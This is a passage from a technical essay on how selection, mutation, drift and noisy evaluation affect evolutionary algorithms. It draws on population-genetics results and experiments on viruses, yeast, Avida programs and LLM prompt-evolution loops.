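which gives χ ≈ 1.59. Hasebe and colleagues proved that the optimum takes on the order of n log n generations below this rate and exponential time above it. At χ = 3 the search stalls with about 73% of the bits correct. In their milder version, the weights are random numbers between 0 and 1, one gain less often outweighs several losses, and the limit rises to about 2.77.

Every bit has the same average weight here, so a net loss of ones lowers the average score. The algorithm accepts this harmful change anyway because it compares scores using only that generation's weights. Drawing fresh test cases for each generation creates a similar situation, although real test cases seldom vary as much as these weights.

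### Too little selection pressure, and too much

Stronger selection is not always safer, although the copying condition suggests that it is. Lehre and Yao (2018) constructed a problem that shows this in *On the Impact of Mutation-Selection Balance on the Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms*. They studied linear ranking, where η (eta) is the top candidate's expected number of copies.

On LeadingOnes, a candidate whose first ξn bits are ones keeps its score if none of those bits flips, which has a probability of about e^(−χξ). The population climbs until η · e^(−χξ) = 1, so it settles near

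ξ = (ln η)/χ

For η = 2 and χ = 1, that is 69% of the string. Lehre and Yao proved that even the luckiest candidates almost certainly need exponential time to get much further.

Their problem has the same scores as LeadingOnes, except that it gives the top score to a small set of strings that resemble partly optimized candidates. These strings begin with a few zeros, continue with ones up to a fraction σ (sigma) of the length, and have a fair number of zeros soon after. When η = e^(χσ), the population stays near σ, a few bit flips away from these strings, and finds one in polynomial time.

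When σ and χ are both 0.5, the balanced value of η is 1.28. If η is lower by any fixed amount, the population stalls too early and the search almost certainly takes exponential time. The expected time is also exponential if η is above about 1.57, because strong selection drives most of the population past σ. The strings near the optimum then rank in the lower half, where they get less than one copy each and die out. Raising the mutation rate can correct this. When η is 1.6, for example, raising χ to 0.94 restores the balance.

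Lehre and Yao designed the problem so that its optimum lies beside a slope that leads away from it, and an engineer may never meet a problem so extreme. But the right balance between selection pressure and mutation rate depends on σ, a property of the problem that the programmer doesn't know beforehand, so no single ratio is right for every problem.

### Why average fitness can fall

Biologists have an exact theory of how selection and mutation combine. In this theory, fitness is the rate at which a type reproduces. In an evolutionary algorithm, that rate depends on both the score and the selection rule. Harris (2026) reviews the theory in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* before adapting it to AI systems that design their successors.

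Let type i have fitness fᵢ, and let z be any trait with a value zᵢ for each type. The Price equation, published by George Price in 1972, splits the change in the population's average z over one generation into two terms:

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ sᵢ(z′ᵢ − zᵢ)

Here f̄ is average fitness, sᵢ is the share of type i among the parents after selection, and z′ᵢ is the average value of z among that type's offspring. The covariance is positive if types with a high z reproduce faster. The sum measures how far mutation moves offspring from their parents.

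If the trait is fitness itself, the equation becomes

change in f̄ = Var(f)/f̄ + Σ sᵢ(f′ᵢ − fᵢ)

Without mutation, offspring have the same fitness as their parents and the second term is zero. That leaves only the variance, which cannot be negative, so average fitness can only rise or stay level. Ronald Fisher published this result in 1930 as the fundamental theorem of natural selection. The rise ends when every remaining type has the same fitness, which cannot exceed the best fitness in the starting population. Only mutation can produce anything better, but it also usually makes the second term negative, because most mutations are harmful.

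Suppose that half a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 2. The average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so selection raises the average by 0.25/1.5, or 0.17. The fitter type now makes up two-thirds of the parents. If mutation turns 10% of its offspring into the weaker type, that lowers the average by 0.07, so the average still rises overall. At 25%, the loss from mutation cancels the gain from selection. At 40%, mutation lowers the average by 0.27, and it drops to 1.4. The average keeps falling over later generations until it reaches 1.2, where the fitter type makes up a fifth of the population.

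The fitter type never dies out in this example, because it reproduces at twice the weaker type's rate and each copy has a 60% chance of being sound. This gives it an effective rate of 1.2, compared with 1 for the weaker type. Selection can therefore favour the better type in every generation while the population gets worse on average.

### Survival of the flattest

The mutation rate can also change which candidates come to dominate the population. A candidate on a narrow peak, where small changes ruin the score, has mostly poor offspring. A lower-scoring candidate on a broad peak has offspring nearly as good as itself, and at a high mutation rate its lineage can grow faster. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest.

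Harris gives a formula for a peak shaped like a bell curve in d dimensions, where each dimension is a number that mutation can alter. If the peak has height h, and ν (nu) is the variance of the mutations divided by the squared width of the peak, a population on it grows in the long run by a factor per generation of

h · [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

In two dimensions, a peak of height 2 with ν = 1 has a growth factor of 0.76. A peak of height 1 that is ten times as broad has ν = 0.01 and a growth factor of 0.90. Only the ratio between these factors matters, since outside limits determine the total population size. The population on the lower peak grows 18% relative to that on the higher peak each generation, so the ratio between them increases more than fivefold in ten generations.

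If the mutations were a tenth as large, the factors would be 1.81 for the high peak and 0.99 for the low one, and the high peak would win easily. The result also depends on the number of dimensions. With ν at 0.1 and 0.001, the high peak wins by 1.46 to 0.97 in two dimensions but loses by 0.09 to 0.73 in twenty. A mutation rate that is safe for a design with two parameters may therefore be too high for one with twenty. The formula assumes an unlimited population and mutations that are equally likely in either direction.

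Wilke and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in Avida, the system of self-copying programs that Covert used. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* describes their experiments. From each common ancestor, they evolved one program at a low mutation rate and another at a high rate, then had the two compete. The program evolved at the high rate was less fit but more robust, meaning that mutations harmed it less. It won once the mutation rate was high enough.

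*Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues, 2007) tested the idea in vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. The researchers compared two populations, A and B, after each had adapted to the same cells for about 100 generations. Among 1,000 individuals from each, A had the fittest but also a long tail of unfit ones, while B's mostly had intermediate fitness. A won when the two competed directly. The researchers then added increasing doses of 5-fluorouracil, a chemical that causes mutations. B did steadily better as the dose rose and won above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second mutagen also shifted the competition in B's favour.

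To check that B was more robust, Sanjuán and colleagues grew 24 lines from each population for about 25 generations, repeatedly restarting each line from very few viruses so that selection had little effect. A's lines lost more fitness. The estimated average harm per damaging mutation was 44% for A and 6% for B, while the estimated rates of harmful mutation did not differ significantly. They also sequenced viruses grown with the mutagen and found more mutations in B than in A, so B did not outcompete A by keeping the chemical out of its genome. The experiment compares only two populations, but the reversal occurred from the same genetic starting points when only the dose changed.

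*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues that the effect is not the opposite of survival of the fittest, because robustness is a component of fitness at high mutation rates, which makes the flattest type the fittest. That is right for a virus, whose success is measured in descendants. But an engineer usually wants the highest-scoring candidate and may not care how its mutated copies perform. For that purpose, the population has lost a valuable candidate. Rudolph's separate record would still hold it, but the population would no longer be searching around it.

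The loss also occurs at mutation rates below the error threshold. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* describes a critical rate at which a population can no longer stay on the higher peak but can still stay on a flatter one. A programmer who watches only for a collapse in scores would miss this change because the population still looks well adapted.

### How much information selection can maintain

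The copying condition concerns a single best string. A broader question is how much of a genome selection can maintain at a given mutation rate. In 1995 R. P. Worden argued that a species can gain only limited genetic information per generation, typically a small fraction of a bit. One bit halves the number of possibilities, so the limit seems to follow from counting deaths. If two parents have 16 offspring and two survive, selection has kept one in eight, which is three bits.

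In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used this reasoning to estimate how much meaningful DNA a mammal can have. He assumed that selection in mammals supplies about one bit per generation, and he applied an old principle, "one mutation, one death". In a stable population, selection must remove harmful mutations as fast as copying introduces them, and a mild mutation spreads to more individuals before it causes a death. Every meaningful DNA letter therefore takes about the same amount of selection to maintain. Assuming one copying error per 100 million letters, he concluded that selection could support at most 100 million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes.

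Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the argument, but it did not give the expected result. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information that selection could support scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which would allow the whole human genome to be meaningful. Yudkowsky added a note to the post advising readers not to cite his calculation.

According to a later summary on the discussion site LessWrong, the one-for-one argument is mistaken because one death can remove many mutations, since individuals with more harmful mutations are more likely to die. Suppose a genome has L sites and an error rate of u per site, so that each copy gains about uL errors. If parents mix their genes at random, the number of errors varies between individuals by roughly √L. Discarding the half with the most errors then lowers the average number of errors by roughly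 √L. Gains and losses balance when L is about 1/u². For u = 0.001, that is a million sites, compared with a thousand under the one-for-one argument.

Watkins reached the same scaling in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* by imagining a prisoner who breeds flies to send messages. The prisoner chooses which flies reproduce, and a friend outside catches one and reads its genome. The length of the longest message that gets through measures how much information selection can put into a genome and keep there.

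If the better half of the population breeds, each survivor has two offspring on average. Exact copies of a short genome can then persist while 2e^(−uL) is above 1, which is the copying condition again. For u = 0.001, the limit is 693 bits. Without recombination, longer genomes raise the limit only to the order of (log N)/u, where N is the population size. With thorough recombination, it rises to about 0.11/u², or 115,000 bits. Watkins suggests that genetic algorithms might therefore hold the most information when their strings are so long that mutation keeps the population from converging.

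David MacKay challenged Worden's limit in 1999. In his model, a population without recombination gains up to about one bit per generation, while one with recombination can gain on the order of the square root of its genome size, or around a thousand bits per generation for a genome of a million bits. Worden replied in 2022 that the model assumes every gene adds separately to fitness, which he considers so unrealistic that the result applies to no actual organism.

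The objection is reasonable, because discarding an individual removes many errors at once only if its low score comes from those errors adding up. If any single error is fatal, each death may remove just one. Strings on OneMax fit MacKay's assumption perfectly, but computer programs often do not, because one wrong instruction can stop the whole program.

A theorem by Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, does not need the assumption. They define genetic information as the difference, in bits, between the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes with and without selection. If type i makes up a share xᵢ of the population and has wᵢ times the average fitness, the cost of selection is

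C = Σ xᵢ wᵢ log₂ wᵢ

and the information gained per generation is at most N·C, or twice that if selection acts on both parents. Discarding half the population at random with respect to everything but fitness, and giving the rest two offspring each, costs one bit. The ceiling for 1,000 asexual candidates is then 1,000 bits, not one.

Selection reaches about N bits per unit of cost only when it is weak. When it is so strong that one variant takes over in a single generation, the yield falls to one bit per unit, which is how earlier calculations that ignored chance arrived at much stricter limits. This example uses a single site, so Worden's objection about adding up genes does not affect it. The theorem gives only a maximum, and actual gains may be far smaller.

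Hledík and colleagues have no comparable theorem for maintaining information. They simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites, free recombination and an error rate of 0.0005 per site. The better variant at each site raised fitness by 1%. Selection maintained 88 bits of information at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation. Per unit of cost, that is about fifty times as much information as their formula gives for strong selection on a single site. Each site held less than a tenth of a bit, and at any given time about a third of the sites still had the worse variant.

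## Small populations: chance, accumulating damage and hitchhiking

In a population as small as the 40 individuals that Hledík and colleagues simulated, chance differences in who reproduces often outweigh a 1% advantage. Biologists call the resulting change genetic drift, and it can spread a harmful mutation to the whole population despite selection against it.

### Genetic drift and fixation

When all N members of a population score the same and the computer fills each new generation by copying members at random, some members leave several copies and others leave none. Eventually, the whole population descends from a single original member. Each original member has the same chance, 1/N, of becoming that ancestor. A neutral mutation that arises in one member therefore has a 1/N chance of spreading to the whole population, which is called fixation.

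Now suppose that carriers of a mutation leave 1 + s times as many copies as the others. The number s is the selection coefficient, and it is negative for a harmful mutation. An approximation that the geneticist Motoo Kimura published in 1962 gives the chance of fixation as

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

This version is for haploid populations, in which each individual has one copy of its genome, as the strings in an evolutionary algorithm do.

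| Population | Mutation that costs 1% | Neutral mutation | Mutation that gains 1% | Sites correct in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 10% | 10.9% | 54% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 1% | 2.3% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 4 in 100 billion | 0.1% | 2.0% | practically all |

In a population of ten, selection hardly affects the fate of a mutation that changes fitness by 1%. In a population of 100, a mutation that lowers fitness by 1% still fixes a third as often as a neutral one, and at 1,000 it practically never does. A larger population helps much less with beneficial mutations. Even at 1,000, a mutation that raises fitness by 1% is lost 98 times out of 100, usually within a few generations, while only a few individuals carry it.

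The last column comes from dividing a gain's chance of fixing by that of an equal loss, which gives e^(2(N−1)s). This is the long-run ratio of correct sites to wrong ones if mutations in both directions are equally common and rare enough to fix or vanish one at a time. With 40 members and s = 0.01, 31% of the sites are wrong, close to the third that Hledík and colleagues found.

The geneticist Tomoko Ohta turned this pattern into a rule in the 1970s. Under her nearly neutral theory, a mutation behaves almost like a neutral one if its effect on fitness, good or bad, is well below 1/N. Michael Lynch later argued that selection can refine a trait only until the next improvement would raise fitness by less than about 1/N. Beyond this "drift barrier", chance undoes improvements as fast as selection adds them. Lynch used the idea to explain why species with small populations tend to copy their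 DNA less accurately.

Population size has no effect on how fast strictly neutral mutations accumulate. A population of N produces N times as many of them as a single lineage, but each has a 1/N chance of fixation, so the two factors cancel. This remains true when selection acts strongly on other parts of the genome, because the whole future population will descend from exactly one present member, and a neutral mutation is equally likely to arise in any member. Neither a larger population nor stricter selection will therefore slow the decay of a program's property that the score does not measure.

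### Why tournaments behave differently

Kimura's formula assumes that a small difference in fitness makes a small difference to the number of copies a candidate leaves, as it does under fitness-proportional selection on raw scores. In a population of 100 where the others all score 50, a candidate that scores 49 has an s of −0.02 and a fixation chance of 0.08%. If it scores 49.95, the chance rises to 0.9%, close to the 1% chance of a neutral mutation.

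Tournament selection and linear ranking ignore how much candidates differ in fitness. In a binary tournament, a candidate that is worse than 99 equally fit others has about a 1% chance of leaving any copy, and about one chance in 10²⁰ of having descendants ten generations later. These figures are the same whether the worse candidate scores 49.95 or zero. A candidate that is better by any margin has about an 80% chance of taking over the population if mutation doesn't damage its copies.

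When scores are exact, Ohta's threshold does not apply to tournament or ranking selection, and drift acts mainly on differences that leave the score unchanged. *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, 1992) describes a function with two equally high peaks, at 0 and 1. A genetic algorithm samples both at first, but random fluctuations eventually move the whole population to one of them.

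This advantage over biological selection depends on the scores being exact. If scores vary from trial to trial by more than the gap between two candidates, a tournament chooses between them almost at random, and slightly harmful mutations can again spread by chance.

### Muller's ratchet

A population can also deteriorate because chance removes its least damaged members. The American geneticist Hermann Muller described the process in 1964 for organisms that reproduce without sex. Their offspring inherit all of the parent's harmful mutations and sometimes gain another. If reverse mutations are too rare to matter, no line of descent can lose the ones it has. Once the last member with the fewest harmful mutations dies without leaving an unmutated copy, the next-best group becomes the best, and the population can't return to its earlier state. Biologists call this a click of Muller's ratchet.

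In 1978, John Haigh estimated how many members the least damaged class has. Let each copy gain U harmful mutations on average, and let each mutation reduce fitness by a fraction s. Without chance effects, the number of mutations per member settles into a Poisson distribution with mean U/s, and the least damaged class has

N · e^(−U/s)

members. With N = 1,000, U = 0.5 and s = 0.1, that is about seven. If each mutation costs only 5%, the average member carries ten more mutations than the cleanest class, and the formula gives 0.05 members, so the class can't last. Milder mutations are more dangerous here because selection removes them more slowly and more of them build up.

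The formula doesn't say how long a small class survives. Heinzel, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2026), in *A small noise approximation for Muller's Ratchet*, write that an exact formula for the click rate seems out of reach. Their calculations point instead to a rule of thumb based on

ψ = N · s · e^(−U/s)

which is the size of the best class multiplied by s. If ψ is much larger than 1, clicks are rare. If it is near 1, the ratchet clicks after a time somewhat longer than (1/s) ln(U/s) generations. In the example with s = 0.1, ψ is 0.67 and that time is only 16 generations. Raising ψ to 10 would take a population of about 15,000, or 4.4 million if s were 0.05.

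Heinzel and colleagues showed in one simulation that even a fairly large best class can disappear. With a population of 10,000, U = 0.04 and s = 0.01, the class starts with about 183 members, but ψ is only 1.8. The ratchet clicked within 2,000 generations in 942 of 1,000 runs. The rule has not yet been proved for large values of U/s, because they could not verify one of its assumptions, but their simulations agree with it.

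Mathematicians have made more progress with a version based on tournaments. In the classical ratchet, a member's advantage over a rival grows with the difference in their mutations. Igelbrink, González Casanova and colleagues (2023), in *Muller's ratchet in a near-critical regime*, analyse a model in which the advantage is the same whether the rival carries one extra mutation or twenty. The size of the best class then depends only on itself, which makes it much easier to study. It fluctuates around

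N(1 − m/s)

where m is the mutation rate and s is the constant advantage. If m exceeds s, the class can't maintain itself.

*The tournament ratchet's clicktime process, and metastability in a Moran model* (Igelbrink, Smadi and Wakolbinger, 2025) proves that when clicks are rare, they follow a Poisson process, so a long period without a click doesn't make the next one more likely. It also derives a formula for the average wait between clicks, which grows roughly exponentially with population size. For m = 0.01 and s = 0.02, the formula gives about 43,000 generations for 1,000 members and more than 11 million for 2,000. These figures are approximate, because the formula becomes exact only as the population grows without limit.

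In that model, most copying is random and tournaments contribute only a slight bias. A genetic algorithm with binary tournaments uses one for every copy. If the best class makes up a share x of the population, a tournament picks one of its members with probability 1 − (1 − x)², and mutation leaves a fraction e^(−χ) of the copies intact. The share is stable when the two effects balance, at

x = 2 − e^χ

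For χ = 0.5 that is 35%, or about 350 of 1,000 members, compared with Haigh's seven. The result doesn't depend on how much damage each mutation does, provided the damage changes the score. The class vanishes at χ = 0.69, which is also the limit the copying condition gives for binary tournaments.

Laboratory experiments have confirmed the ratchet in viruses, bacteria and yeast under strong drift and without recombination. Small numbers also matter at the edge of a spreading population, where a few individuals start each new settlement. Foutel-Rodier and Etheridge introduced a version of the ratchet to find out whether harmful mutations can spread with such an expansion, and *A functional law of large numbers for a spatial model* (2026) studies that version.

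Muller's assumption that harmful mutations are not reversed doesn't hold for bit strings, because mutation can flip a wrong bit back. With 1,000 bits and χ = 0.5, a given wrong bit flips back in one copy out of 2,000. The damage therefore levels off where repairs balance new losses. A random mutation is far less likely to restore all ten instructions to a program that has lost them, so Muller's assumption is closer to the truth in that case.

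### How small populations adapt to drift

In *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations* (2017), LaBar and Adami tested whether a small population can evolve designs that resist this kind of decay. They used Avida, the system of self-copying programs from Covert's experiments, to evolve 100 populations of 100 programs and 100 populations of 10,000, each for 100,000 generations. The starting program had 50 instructions, and about one offspring in ten carried a mutation. Programs could improve only by copying themselves faster. Each newborn program replaced a random member of the population, which made drift strong in the small populations.

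From each population, LaBar and Adami took the most common program and tested every possible change to a single instruction. The small populations had reached a lower median fitness, 1.85 times the ancestor's compared with 2.05 times for the large ones. Their programs also responded differently to mutation:

| Median share of possible mutations | Small populations | Large populations |
|---|---|---|
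| Beneficial | 2.6% | 0.08% |
| Neutral | 40% | 26% |
| Harmful, by less than 5% | 11% | 31% |
| Harmful, by 5% or more | 8% | 5% |
| Lethal | 33% | 37% |

Programs from small and large populations differ mainly in their mildly harmful mutations, the ones that drift can fix. To test whether this difference mattered, LaBar and Adami started ten new populations of 50 from each of the 200 programs and let them evolve for 1,000 generations. The median loss of fitness was 1% for programs from small populations and 6% for programs from large ones. The difference in mild mutations remained when they compared programs of equal fitness from the two groups, so lower fitness in the small populations could not alone explain it.

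The small populations' programs had fewer possible mutations with mild effects, but a random mutation reduced average fitness to about 61% of its previous value in both groups. This differs from survival of the flattest, in which the winning designs suffer less from mutation on average.

LaBar and Adami explain the result with a model of two peaks. A population reaches the higher peak through n small improvements and the other through one large improvement, but the second peak is lower by ε. A small population can climb the first peak, but drift soon undoes some of the small steps. It can hold the large step because losing it would be very costly. Using the fixation formula, they calculated that a population spends more time on the lower peak if it has fewer members than

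N = 1 + (n − 1) · ln(1/κ) / (2ε)

where κ is the share of mutations that are beneficial, divided by their average benefit. With κ = 0.01 and a lower peak that is 2% short, the threshold is about 116 members for two small steps and about 460 for five.

In a further experiment, they evolved 100 small populations while blocking every harmful mutation with the same kind of filter Covert used. Median fitness rose to 2.05, the same as in the large populations, so a shortage of beneficial mutations can't explain why the small populations had fallen behind. The filtered programs had more possible mild mutations (19%) and lost 5% in the drift test.

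Covert's filter had the opposite effect and lowered final fitness. But his populations had up to 10,000 members, and his programs earned rewards for logic functions. LaBar and Adami omitted these rewards because mutations in logic functions tend to be severe, which would have left few mild ones for drift to fix. Population size is therefore only one possible reason for the difference. Whether harmful mutations are worth keeping seems to depend on how often they lead to something better and how well the population can remove the rest.

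### Hitchhiking

A harmful mutation is much more likely to fix if it shares a candidate with a beneficial one. In the population of 1,000, a mutation that lowers fitness by 1% fixes four times in 100 billion. If it occurs in the same copy as a mutation that raises fitness by 3%, and recombination never separates them, the pair behaves like a single mutation that raises fitness by 2%. It then fixes 3.9% of the time, almost a billion times as often. A larger population doesn't reduce this probability, which would still be 3.9% with a million members.

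Mitchell and colleagues discovered how much harm this can do on a problem they had designed to suit genetic algorithms. They divided a string of 64 bits into eight blocks of eight. A block scored 8 points if all its bits were ones and nothing otherwise. Completing two neighbouring blocks added a bonus of 16 points, completing half the string added 32, and completing the whole string added another 64. They called the problem a Royal Road because they expected crossover to quickly assemble finished blocks into larger ones.

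The algorithm had 128 strings and needed 590 generations on average with crossover and 1,022 without. But it needed only 427 when the researchers removed the bonuses for pairs and halves, so rewarding partial progress had slowed the search.

A string with two neighbouring blocks scored 32 points, against 8 for a string with one. Copies of the two-block string nearly filled the population within a few generations, carrying whatever zeros it had in its other blocks. Mitchell and colleagues tracked the share of strings that contained each block. As a pair spread, strings that had completed other blocks often died out. Those blocks became rare and sometimes disappeared, and the search had to find them again.

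In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest then removed all the bonuses, so that a string earned only 8 points per finished block. They compared the genetic algorithm with a hill climber that keeps one string, repeatedly flips a random bit and accepts the result unless the score falls. The hill climber found the optimum after 6,179 evaluations on average, and the genetic algorithm after 61,334. Two other hill climbers, which accepted only improvements, never found it within 256,000 evaluations.

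The hill climber's time is easy to predict. It needs about 301 evaluations to complete a block if every flip falls inside it. As more blocks are finished, more flips land in them and are wasted. With one block left, only one flip in eight can help. Adding up the stages gives

301 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 6,550

which is close to the measured average. This search is slow but never loses a finished block. The genetic algorithm can lose one whenever a better string takes over, and it then spends many evaluations on near-copies of that string.

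Howard and Sheppard (2004), in *The Royal Road Not Taken*, estimated how many of a genetic algorithm's evaluations were due to hitchhiking. Their model treats the bits of an unfinished block as freshly random in every generation, so particular zeros can't spread with a successful string. With the original settings, the model needed 18,432 evaluations, while a real genetic algorithm needed 64,490. By this measure, hitchhiking accounted for about 70% of the real algorithm's evaluations.

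Even without it, the model took three times as long as the hill climber. Howard and Sheppard attributed much of the remaining gap to chance in which individuals leave copies. They calculated that a population of 128 would need only about 3,900 evaluations if it behaved like an infinitely large one.

### Recombination, larger populations and elitism

Recombination can separate a beneficial mutation from its harmful companions. McDonald, Rice and Desai (2016), in *Sex Speeds Adaptation by Altering the Dynamics of Molecular Evolution*, evolved yeast for about 1,000 generations. Some populations reproduced only by cell division, while others also mated, though only about every 90 generations. The mating populations adapted faster. DNA sequencing showed that substantially harmful mutations had hitchhiked to fixation in the asexual populations, but recombination prevented this in the mating ones.

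Crossover also works against the ratchet. If two parents each carry one harmful mutation, at different sites, and a child takes each site from either parent at random, the child has neither mutation a quarter of the time. The population can thus regain a class of less-mutated members that it had lost. But crossover can't remove a mutation that every member carries, because it only rearranges what the population already contains.

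Crossover is more likely to separate two bits that are farther apart. In the Royal Road experiments, it cut 70% of parent pairs at one of 63 places. It therefore separated a zero right beside a finished block from that block in only about 1% of matings, but a zero 30 places away in 33%. This fits the observation by Mitchell and colleagues that hitchhiking especially delayed the discovery of blocks close to a successful one.

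Taking each bit at random from either parent would separate neighbouring bits half the time, but it would also break up finished blocks of eight ones. If the other parent has random bits in that block, the child has all eight ones only about 10% of the time.

Weaker selection gives crossover more time to work before one string takes over. In a follow-up problem with 128 bits, Mitchell and colleagues raised the score by only 0.2 for each new level of assembly and used 500 strings. The genetic algorithm reached the third of four levels about twice as often as the hill climber, and faster, although neither reached the fourth within a million evaluations. Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*, explain that no setting removes the problem completely because selection has to be strong enough to preserve good blocks but weak enough to keep one from crowding out the others. More mutation restores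 lost variety but also damages finished blocks.

Larger populations reduce drift and greatly slow the ratchet, but each additional member requires another evaluation in every generation. On the Royal Road without bonuses, Howard and Sheppard found that a population of about 500 strings worked best, cutting the total from 64,490 evaluations to 33,041. With about 8,000 strings, the algorithm took as few generations as their model without chance effects. But ten generations of that size require 80,000 evaluations, more than the original algorithm needed for its entire search.

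Elitism stops the ratchet if the scores are exact, because the algorithm can't lose its best score by chance. It doesn't stop hitchhiking, because it preserves the best string's zeros along with the rest of the string. The algorithm can also still lose a finished block that exists only in a lower-scoring string.

The successful hill climber was elitist too, but it changed only one bit at a time. A harmful flip never occurred with a beneficial one that could outweigh it, so the hill climber always rejected it when comparing scores. Standard mutation at χ = 1 flips two or more bits in about 26% of copies, and each of those copies can combine a gain with a smaller loss. Testing changes one at a time prevents this, but it also rules out improvements that need two simultaneous changes.

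## Noisy scores: accepting a worse variant by mistake

The hill climber on the Royal Road could reject every harmful flip because its score was an exact count of finished blocks. Outside test problems, most scores are estimates from samples. A game-playing program gets different results against different opponents, and a language model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. When the computer compares two such estimates, a worse variant can win by luck.

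### How a worse child passes

Suppose a parent solves 50% of all tasks of some kind and its child solves 48%. The computer tests each on its own random set of n tasks and keeps the one that solves more, or picks one at random if they tie. The measured gap between them has a standard deviation of about √(0.5/n), which is 7 percentage points for 100 tasks, so a true difference of 2 points is hard to detect.

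The last column of the table applies if nine in ten children are 2 points worse than the parent and one in ten is 2 points better.

| Tasks per candidate | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that the worse child wins | Harmful share of accepted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 points | 39% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 19% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 0.2% | 2% |

With 100 tasks, the rule accepts 61% of good children and 39% of bad ones. Most of the children it accepts are still bad, because bad children are so much more common.

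Testing both candidates on the same tasks makes the gap between their scores less noisy without more tests, because tasks that both solve or both fail no longer affect it. Suppose the parent alone solves 6% of the tasks and the child alone solves 4%. The standard deviation of the gap then falls to about √(0.1/n) for n tasks. With 1,000 tasks, the worse child outscores the parent only 2.3% of the time, compared with 19% when the two are tested on separate tasks.

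### The winner's curse

Choosing the best of several noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. If 20 candidates all truly solve 50% of tasks and the computer tests each on 100 tasks, their scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears about 9 points better than it is.

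Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for candidates that do differ. If their true values have a standard deviation of s and the noise has a standard deviation of e, the winner's score overstates its true value by

κ · e² / √(s² + e²)

on average, where κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws. With 20 candidates and s and e both at 5 points, the winner appears 13 points above the average candidate. Half of that lead is real.

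Rejecting candidates that score below the parent doesn't remove the bias. If a child is truly 5 points worse and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 5 points, the child passes 16% of the time. When it passes, it scores an average of 2.6 points above the parent.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions (TREC), identifying what bank customers wanted (Banking77) or solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each generation, the model wrote four new instructions. The loop scored them on a fixed selection set and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 tasks that the loop never used for selection.

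The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. These loops therefore roughly matched the case in the table's last column.

In the pre-registered part of the study, the final instruction's score on a selection set of 16 tasks exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 tasks, the excess was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, the average recorded gain in loops with 16 tasks was 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

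A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, had the same problem when it started from a competent instruction. With 16 tasks, the reported gain on TREC was 14.8 points, but average held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Hu and Tang restarted GEPA, a widely used program for evolving instructions, from its own best result with 16 validation tasks. The reported gains were 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

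In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) found a smaller gap in code generation. The study evolved a population of 20 pipelines in which small language models write a program, run it and try to repair it. Each generation used only 25 problems, so one lucky answer raised a pipeline's score by 4 percentage points. On the full set of 164 problems, the best evolved pipeline solved 106 in a single run but averaged 98.2 over five runs. The scores of three hand-built pipelines also dropped, and all four declines were between 5 and 7% of the original scores.

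The winner's curse predicts the evolved pipeline's decline. The hand-built pipelines' declines are harder to explain, since an unselected run should fall below its average as often as above it. Perhaps those runs had also been chosen for their high scores, or something else changed between the tests. Search scores were also a poor guide to which search run had produced the better pipeline. One run's champion solved 22 of its 25 problems and averaged 93.8 over five full runs, while another's solved 21 and averaged 98.2. However, those averages differ by only about one standard deviation.

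### How much noise a simple algorithm tolerates

Theorists usually model noise on OneMax by copying the string, flipping each bit of the copy with probability q/n, and counting the ones in the copy. This flips q bits on average and leaves the original string unchanged. Most analyses also assume re-evaluation, which *On the Robustness of Median Sampling in Noisy Evolutionary Optimization* (2019) defines as scoring the parent again each time the algorithm compares it with an offspring.

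Under these conditions, the (1+1) algorithm, with one parent and one offspring, tolerates very little noise. A rough calculation shows why. Near the optimum, about 37% of copies lose exactly one correct bit. The algorithm accepts such a copy if it also misreads one of the parent's correct bits, because the two scores then tie. For small q, that makes the chance of a loss about q/e per generation. If k bits are wrong, the chance of repairing one is about k/(en). The two balance when

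k = qn

The number of wrong bits fluctuates around this value and is zero by chance in a fraction e^(−qn) of generations. For n = 1,000 and q = 0.7%, the string has about seven wrong bits on average and is perfect in about one generation in a thousand. At q = 5%, it has about 50 wrong bits on average and is perfect in about two generations out of 10²².

The runtime therefore stays polynomial only if qn grows no faster than log n, so q can be at most of order (log n)/n. *Running Time Analysis of the (1+1)-EA for OneMax and LeadingOnes* (2017) proves the same limit for p in a closely related model, where most evaluations are exact but a fraction p of them misread the string. The runtime is polynomial up to that order and more than polynomial above it.

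Noise added directly to the score has a similar effect. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova, 2024) reviews results for normally distributed errors. For n = 1,000, the (1+1) algorithm keeps its usual speed on OneMax if the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. If the standard deviation is a full point, the value of one bit, the runtime is exponential.

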